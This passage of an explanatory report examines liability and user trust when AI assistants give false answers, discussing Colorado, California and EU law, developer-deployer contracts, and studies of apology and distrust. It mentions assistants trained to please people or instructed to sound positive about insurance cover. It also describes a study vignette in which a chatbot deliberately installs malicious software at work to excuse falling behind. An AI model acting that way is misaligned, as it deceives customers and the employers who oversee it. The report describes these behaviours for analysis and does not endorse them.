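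The proposal would also do little when the model's share of the blame falls on the victim, as its proponents acknowledge. In 23 of the 97 judgements, that share shifted only to the victim, and joint liability applies only after the court has deducted the victim's fault. Joint liability would help the insurer's customer if the developer went bankrupt, but she would still lose $600 if jurors decided she was 30% at fault. Employer-style liability would protect her better, because it would move the model's share to the insurer before the court calculated her deduction.

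### New rules in Colorado and California

Colorado has written a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers, but only for discrimination. The state legislature's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes it as narrower than the state's earlier AI law, which never took effect.

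When someone sues over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the court must decide what share of the fault belongs to the developer and what share to the deployer. If a bank's loan software discriminated against women, for example, a court might find the bank 70% at fault for ignoring complaints and the developer 30% at fault for poor testing. The developer would owe nothing if the bank had used the software in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to. The law creates no new joint and several liability, although Nguyen and colleagues recommend it.

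The insurer's customer could not use this rule, because she is not complaining of discrimination. The law might also not cover the assistant she used, because it exempts chatbots that answer consumers' questions if nobody intends or markets them for important decisions and a usage policy forbids using them that way. An assistant that decided claims would not be exempt.

The law's duties to share information could still be a useful template. A developer must tell deployers about a covered system's known limitations and any significant changes to it. The developer can announce changes in release notes only if it also notifies each deployer directly. A similar duty would make it harder for an insurer's supplier to disclose a new fault only on the ninth page of a document. A deployer that ignored the notice would find it harder to claim it didn't know about the fault.

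Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and it can present evidence that any other person or company was at fault. In a California court, the insurer could therefore not blame the assistant, but it could blame how the developer trained it or the customer's failure to read her policy. The statute does not specify who should take the model's share of the blame, so some of it could still fall on the customer.

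### What the European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly includes software and AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older rules still cover earlier products.

The directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

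- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property that the victim uses only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work

This list does not include purely financial loss, which, according to the directive's preamble, should not by itself trigger liability. A European customer who lost the money she paid for a holiday after a false answer about her cover would have no claim under the directive. She could still sue under national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

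People can claim compensation for damage of a kind that the directive covers. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user fell ill, the user could claim lost wages as well as medical costs. They might face a dispute about whether the chatbot's answer was a product, because the preamble excludes "information" and gives the contents of e-books as an example. The user would presumably argue that the fault lay in the software that produced the answer, not just in the words.

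The losses in three of the four cases in the mock-juror experiment don't seem to qualify under the list. The kidnapping victims lost money to a scammer, the author lost a book deal, and the shop owner lost business data. Only the weight-loss case involved a personal injury, and the AI system's plan did no harm in that case.

When the directive does apply, it is more generous to victims than the American rules. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a warning cannot make up for a defect. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as the directive requires. It must also presume a defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The preamble gives as one example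 a claim that would require the victim to explain how an AI system works internally. Such rules would have made it easier for Walters, who lost against OpenAI partly because he could not show what it had done wrong, but the directive does not cover damage to reputation.

Both the developer of a model and the company that deploys it in an assistant could be liable under the directive. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that presents itself as one by putting its own name on a product, as a deployer might do with an assistant. If the model is a defective component of the assistant, the two companies are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from either. The developer can escape liability if it proves that the defect came from the deployer's design or instructions.

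A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault, so blame could shift to victims in Europe too. The directive does not let a court reduce compensation on the ground that a third party contributed to the harm. If the friend's advice to fast and a defective diet plan had together caused the kidney damage, the AI company would have had to pay for the friend's part as well.

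### Contracts between developer and deployer

Nguyen and colleagues left the division between developer and deployer out of their experiment because they expect contracts and settlements to decide it. Such contracts can include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, or a cap on how much one party can owe. These terms generally affect which company finally bears a loss, but not what the customer can claim from either.

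Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update makes the model omit policy exclusions, and 300 of the insurer's customers each win $1,800. The insurer pays them $540,000 and asks the developer to reimburse it. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees of $100,000, the insurer is left with $440,000, even if the developer's training was the main cause. If the contract instead has the insurer indemnify the developer, the developer may bear none of the loss. Such terms give the insurer a strong reason to test the assistant, but they weaken the developer's reason to fix the training, which only the developer can do.

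A large insurer could ask for a lower price or the developer's test results in return, but a small one may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers. Nguyen and colleagues describe both sides as well placed to negotiate, which seems optimistic for a small travel insurer dealing with a leading AI company.

Lawmakers have started to limit these bargains. Colorado's new law voids any term that protects a developer or deployer from paying for its own part in unlawful discrimination, though either company can still buy insurance. Under the European directive, no contract can reduce what a company owes an injured person. A company that has paid the victim can seek reimbursement from the others that are liable, but if it builds a small supplier's software into its product, it can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from that supplier. According to the directive's preamble, this waiver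 is meant to support innovation by small software firms, so it would not protect a large AI developer.

A contract can also affect how much fault each company has in the first place, for example by specifying whether the insurer can read the model's reasoning traces. If the contract denies the insurer access, the developer is the only company that could have caught the contradiction before the customer saw the answer.

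## How blame affects trust

Even if the insurer's customer gets her $2,000 back, she will have to decide whether to ask the assistant anything again. Her decision should depend partly on whom she blames, because what she thinks caused the false answer affects what she should expect next time. If the cause will last, she should expect more errors. If the insurer could have removed the cause and chose not to, she has reason to doubt the insurer as well as its software. If the cause was an accident or her own mistake, she learns much less about what to expect.

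| What she thinks went wrong | Will it last? | What she has reason to trust less |
|---|---|---|
| She described her situation badly | Not if she takes more care | Her own questions |
| The insurer had loaded last year's policy and has since replaced it | No | The insurer's care with documents, a little |
| The developer trained the model to please people | Until it retrains the model | The model, and other companies' assistants that use it |
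| The insurer told the assistant to sound positive about cover | As long as it suits the insurer | Anything the insurer tells her, even by phone |

She can therefore lose trust in one answer, the model, the insurer or AI in general without losing trust in the others. For example, she might think the model is hopeless but still trust the insurer to put things right.

### What people say and what they do

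People may also say that they distrust an assistant and still follow its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the student, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had been unsure about.

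| The assistant's record | Rated reliability (1–7) | Students who took its side in the fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| Half right | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

Students who had seen the assistant fail four times out of four rated it unreliable, yet most replaced their own answer with the assistant's. Jones and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce an average switching rate of 40%, because the students were so unsure of these answers.

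Unlike the students, people in later experiments got no feedback. An always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and an always-right one 38%, so they had not learned to prefer the better assistant. Most of the insurer's customers also get no feedback. Someone who gets a false answer about cancellation and never cancels will not find out that it was false, and has no reason to trust the assistant less.

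People who know a chatbot has misled them react very differently. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said such experiences had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some trusted chatbots with everyday questions but not important ones.

People may also keep using an assistant they no longer trust. If the insurer has closed its phone line, a customer who no longer believes the assistant may have to keep using it. She would probably blame the insurer more because she had no choice, as Castillo and colleagues' participants did, but the insurer's usage figures would not show her loss of trust.

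### Whether the cause of an error matters

Some evidence suggests that people forgive errors they expect to be temporary. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes earlier research in which, after seeing an adviser make mistakes, people turned away from an algorithm more than from a person, unless the algorithm could learn. Some chatbot users seem to assume that chatbots can learn. In *Who's Sorry Now*, about 10% of participants' comments on a chatbot that had given the wrong time for a booking expressed hope that it would learn. But a language model usually does not learn from a customer's complaint unless someone retrains it or changes its instructions.

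The same participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the booking error than after it invented an academic source. This fits the idea that people lose less trust in a chatbot when the user is partly to blame for its error, because about 12% of comments blamed the user for the booking error and only 4% for the invented source. But a sexist career suggestion also reduced trust more than the booking error did, although 10% of comments blamed the user for the suggestion.

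People may be unable to tell why an assistant gave wrong answers. Jones and colleagues asked students how likely it was that the assistant had made honest errors, and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers. For the always-wrong assistant, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The students had noticed the errors but could not tell whether they were honest or the result of instructions to mislead. The insurer's customer would need to know which it was, because she can guard against honest errors by checking the answers, but would have reason to change insurer if the assistant had been told to mislead her.

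The customer might also decide that the assistant is useless for everything if she thinks anyone could have applied the clause it got wrong. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people infer too much when an AI system fails at something humans find easy. A model can fail at such a task and still do well at harder ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether blaming software protects a company's reputation. Longoni and colleagues cite a study by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi in which people reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had caused harm than when a person had, because they held the algorithm less responsible. But Pavone and colleagues found that customers blamed a company more for a chatbot's poor service than for an employee's. The results may differ because people react differently to a brand scandal in the news than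 to a bad experience they have themselves.

### How distrust spreads from one AI system to others

A customer misled by one insurer's assistant may avoid every insurer's assistant. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people on this spread of distrust. The work appeared online in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. In one experiment, participants read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after either an algorithm or a person recalculated it. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The algorithm averaged 5.32 out of 7 and the person 4.84. A similar gap appeared among people who worked or had trained in technology.

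Everyone in that comparison read about a failure, so the gap could partly reflect existing doubts about algorithms. Another experiment makes this less likely, because the gap nearly disappeared when participants read that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common. Longoni and colleagues conclude that distrust spreads because people think algorithms are all alike.

They also tested whether the gap arose because people attributed an algorithm's failure to the algorithm itself and a person's failure to circumstances. It did not, which is evidence against the idea that the spread depends on where people place the cause. However, the researchers adapted the questions for this test from work on human motivation, and some fit software poorly. For instance, participants had to say whether the algorithm had done its task out of "intrinsic motivation".

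The belief that algorithms are alike was probably wrong for American benefit systems, which agencies build themselves or buy from different suppliers. It is more reasonable for today's assistants, because many companies build on the same few models. If two insurers use the same model, a fault in one insurer's assistant is evidence that the other's may share it. Customers seldom know which model either insurer uses, so they can't tell when a fault in one assistant is a good reason to distrust the other.

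In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied moral judgements instead of expected errors. Their participants read about a chatbot or human assistant that either deliberately installed malicious software at work, to have an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the sabotage lowered opinions of that kind of assistant in general, and the effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

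In the second experiment, 684 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely AIs as a group and humans as a group were to act immorally.

| | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general, when an AI did it | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general, when a human did it | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, in which people judge AIs more harshly. The sabotage did lower participants' opinion of AIs more than their opinion of humans, but they still thought worse of humans afterwards. The experiment also concerned intentional harm, and a customer who attributes a false answer to error might not generalise in the same way.

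Later studies come closer to language models but don't repeat these experiments. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied whether people's views of a single assistant carry over from one task to the next. Its 240 participants used a simulated AI system with scripted answers for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. For every 10-point difference in their estimates of the system's accuracy after one task, their starting estimates for the next task differed by 3 to 4 points.

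Biswas and colleagues consider it irrational to let a system's performance on one task affect how much we trust it on another. That seems too strict, because a system's accuracy at one task is some evidence about its accuracy at another. The insurer's customer would be sensible to have some doubts about the assistant's answers on lost luggage.

Distrust is sometimes limited to one kind of question. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), Chinese middle-school students who got a series of poor answers tended to ask fewer questions of that kind, without losing trust in the chatbot or in AI generally. The students may have had many good answers to weigh against the bad ones, whereas Longoni and colleagues' participants knew only about a failure.

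Reactions may also soften as AI becomes more common. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, by Tariq and Koehler, reports two studies with 1,199 people. Participants judged an algorithm's error more harshly than a human's if they had read that humans usually made the decision. The difference shrank or disappeared if they had read that algorithms usually did. This framing had an especially strong effect on whether participants recommended a human or an algorithm for future decisions.

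### Which apologies people prefer

If the customer tells the assistant that it misled her, it will probably apologise. *Who's Sorry Now* compared three styles of apology. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added the cause of the error, and an empathic one acknowledged the error's effect on the user. The 162 participants watched a fictional user, Alice, catch a chatbot making the booking error, inventing the source and giving the sexist career advice. For each error, they chose between apologies shown in pairs, and the correction that followed was always the same.

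Participants preferred the explanatory apology for the booking error and the empathic one for the sexist advice. They had no clear preference among the apologies for the invented source. The rote apology ranked last overall, though some people liked it for being short.

About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. Among those who rejected one, 12% saw it as an excuse or an attempt to shift blame. This was a particular problem with the sexist advice, which the explanatory apology attributed to stereotypes in the training data.

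The content of the explanations may also have mattered. For the booking, the chatbot said it had overlooked a time difference, which sounds like a single slip. For the invented source, it said it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. That explanation is honest, but it gives Alice reason to expect the same error again. *Who's Sorry Now* suggests instead that people have no familiar way of responding to invented facts.

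Participants mostly did not hold the chatbot responsible for its actions, rating its control and responsibility at 2.5 out of 7 on average. When they explained their ratings, 39% said a chatbot is only code, 30% called it a machine without consciousness, and 31% pointed to the humans involved. One wrote that "it is on the creators to make them tools worth using". A single category covers all the humans, including users, so we can't tell from these figures how many people distinguished the programmer from the company.

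The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether it restored their trust. Alice also got a correct answer and was satisfied by the end of every conversation, whereas the insurer's customer has already lost her money.

### Accepting blame and paying compensation

Systems that accept blame usually regain more trust than those that shift it, according to *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on robots and other AI systems. Blaming the user works badly. Kim and Song found an exception for machine-like systems, which did better when they blamed something external, while humanlike systems did better when they blamed themselves. An insurer that gives its assistant a name and a personality may therefore lose more trust when the assistant makes excuses.

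*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes research on robots showing that denying an error can be worse than saying nothing, and that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as errors accumulate. A broken promise damages trust more than a simpler response would have. An assistant that promises never to repeat a mistake is taking a risk, because it usually has no way to keep the promise.

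An apology from a model is weak evidence about what the model will do next. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), AI agents played a game in which they could apologise to one another, pay compensation and then choose whether to cooperate. Apologetic wording was not a reliable sign of either payment or cooperation. A Mistral model twice expressed regret in identical words, but paid 3 units one time and nothing the other.

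A chatbot's competence probably affects trust more than its warmth does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied how warm and how competent a chatbot seemed to 58 of their participants. Raising competence from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 2.3 points on a 7-point scale, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. The study did not look at recovery from errors, but its results suggest that a correct answer next time would restore more trust than a kinder apology.

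*Who's Sorry Now* cites a study of robots by Zhang and colleagues in which compensation alone gave people more immediate satisfaction, but an apology that acknowledged and explained the error led to more trust and willingness to return. Unlike compensation, an explanation helps people judge whether there will be another error. After a $2,000 loss, though, an apology without payment would probably seem inadequate.

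The insurer could also disclose facts the assistant does not have, such as how many customers got the same false answer, what caused it and what has changed since. This should help most if the cause is gone. If the cause was the developer's latest update, disclosure would also give other insurers' customers a reason to doubt the assistants those insurers use, which would be useful to the customers even if it hurt the developer.

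### Whether accountability makes people rely on AI more

A common argument for clear liability rules is that they would increase trust in AI. They could do this by making companies more careful, in which case the extra trust is warranted. But they could also make customers less careful, because someone else will pay for any mistake.

Suppose again that the assistant gives 500 wrong answers in every 100,000, and that each error costs a customer $2,000. She can avoid the risk by phoning, which takes $5 worth of her time. If she has to bear any loss herself, relying on the assistant costs her $10 on average, so she should phone. If the insurer has to pay for every error, she has no financial reason to phone, even though the assistant is no more accurate.

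Now suppose the insurer, because it is liable, adds an automatic check that catches 350 of the 500 errors. The average loss falls to $3 per answer, so phoning is no longer worth $5 even for a customer who would get no compensation. The assistant's accuracy now justifies her extra reliance.

Less checking by customers isn't necessarily bad. If all 100,000 phoned, they would spend $500,000 worth of time, and the insurer could probably prevent most of the errors for much less. The argument is weaker when money cannot undo the harm. A patient should still check a dose of medicine with a pharmacist, even if the compensation for a wrong answer would be generous.

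Real customers are unlikely to calculate like this. Few know the liability rules, and Moffatt had to go to a tribunal to get C$812 from Air Canada. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's reliance on the AI system depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was. Liability might therefore affect reliance mostly by changing that belief. If an insurer promises to honour every answer its assistant gives, customers could reasonably infer that it expects few errors.

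People may also be reassured too easily. In another experiment by Longoni and colleagues, participants who had read about one algorithm's failure rated how likely a second algorithm was to make mistakes. The average was 5.39 out of 7 if the algorithm decided alone, 4.60 for a person working without an algorithm, and 4.30 if the algorithm was used but a person made the final decision. The story gave no evidence that the person would catch any of the algorithm's errors. An insurer might therefore reassure customers by having an employee approve an AI's answers, even if the employee has no time to read them.

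An insurer could test the effect of liability directly by promising half its customers that it will honour whatever the assistant tells them, then recording how many in each group check the policy or call the company before they act. If it also varied whether customers could see the assistant's error rate, it could find out whether the promise changes their behaviour even when they know the error rate, or only when they have to guess it.

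### Users who stay and users who leave

These studies reveal little about what misled users do over months or years. Jones and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues tracked changes in trust only over a series of questions or tasks. Surveys can cover longer periods but depend on memory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), for example, asks people who have experienced a failure by an AI agent how likely they were afterwards to give agents similar tasks, and their answers may differ from what they did. A survey of current users would also miss everyone who had quit, and so make trust look more resilient than it is.

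A company's records could provide better evidence. The insurer could identify customers who got a false answer about cover and later had a claim rejected, then count how many used the assistant again or renewed their policies. It would need to compare them with customers whose claims it rejected after a correct answer, because a rejected claim may drive people away by itself. Renewal is an imperfect sign of trust, since some people will stay for the price. To learn whether blame made a difference, the insurer would have to ask both groups, soon after the rejection and before they decided whether to stay, whom they held responsible.
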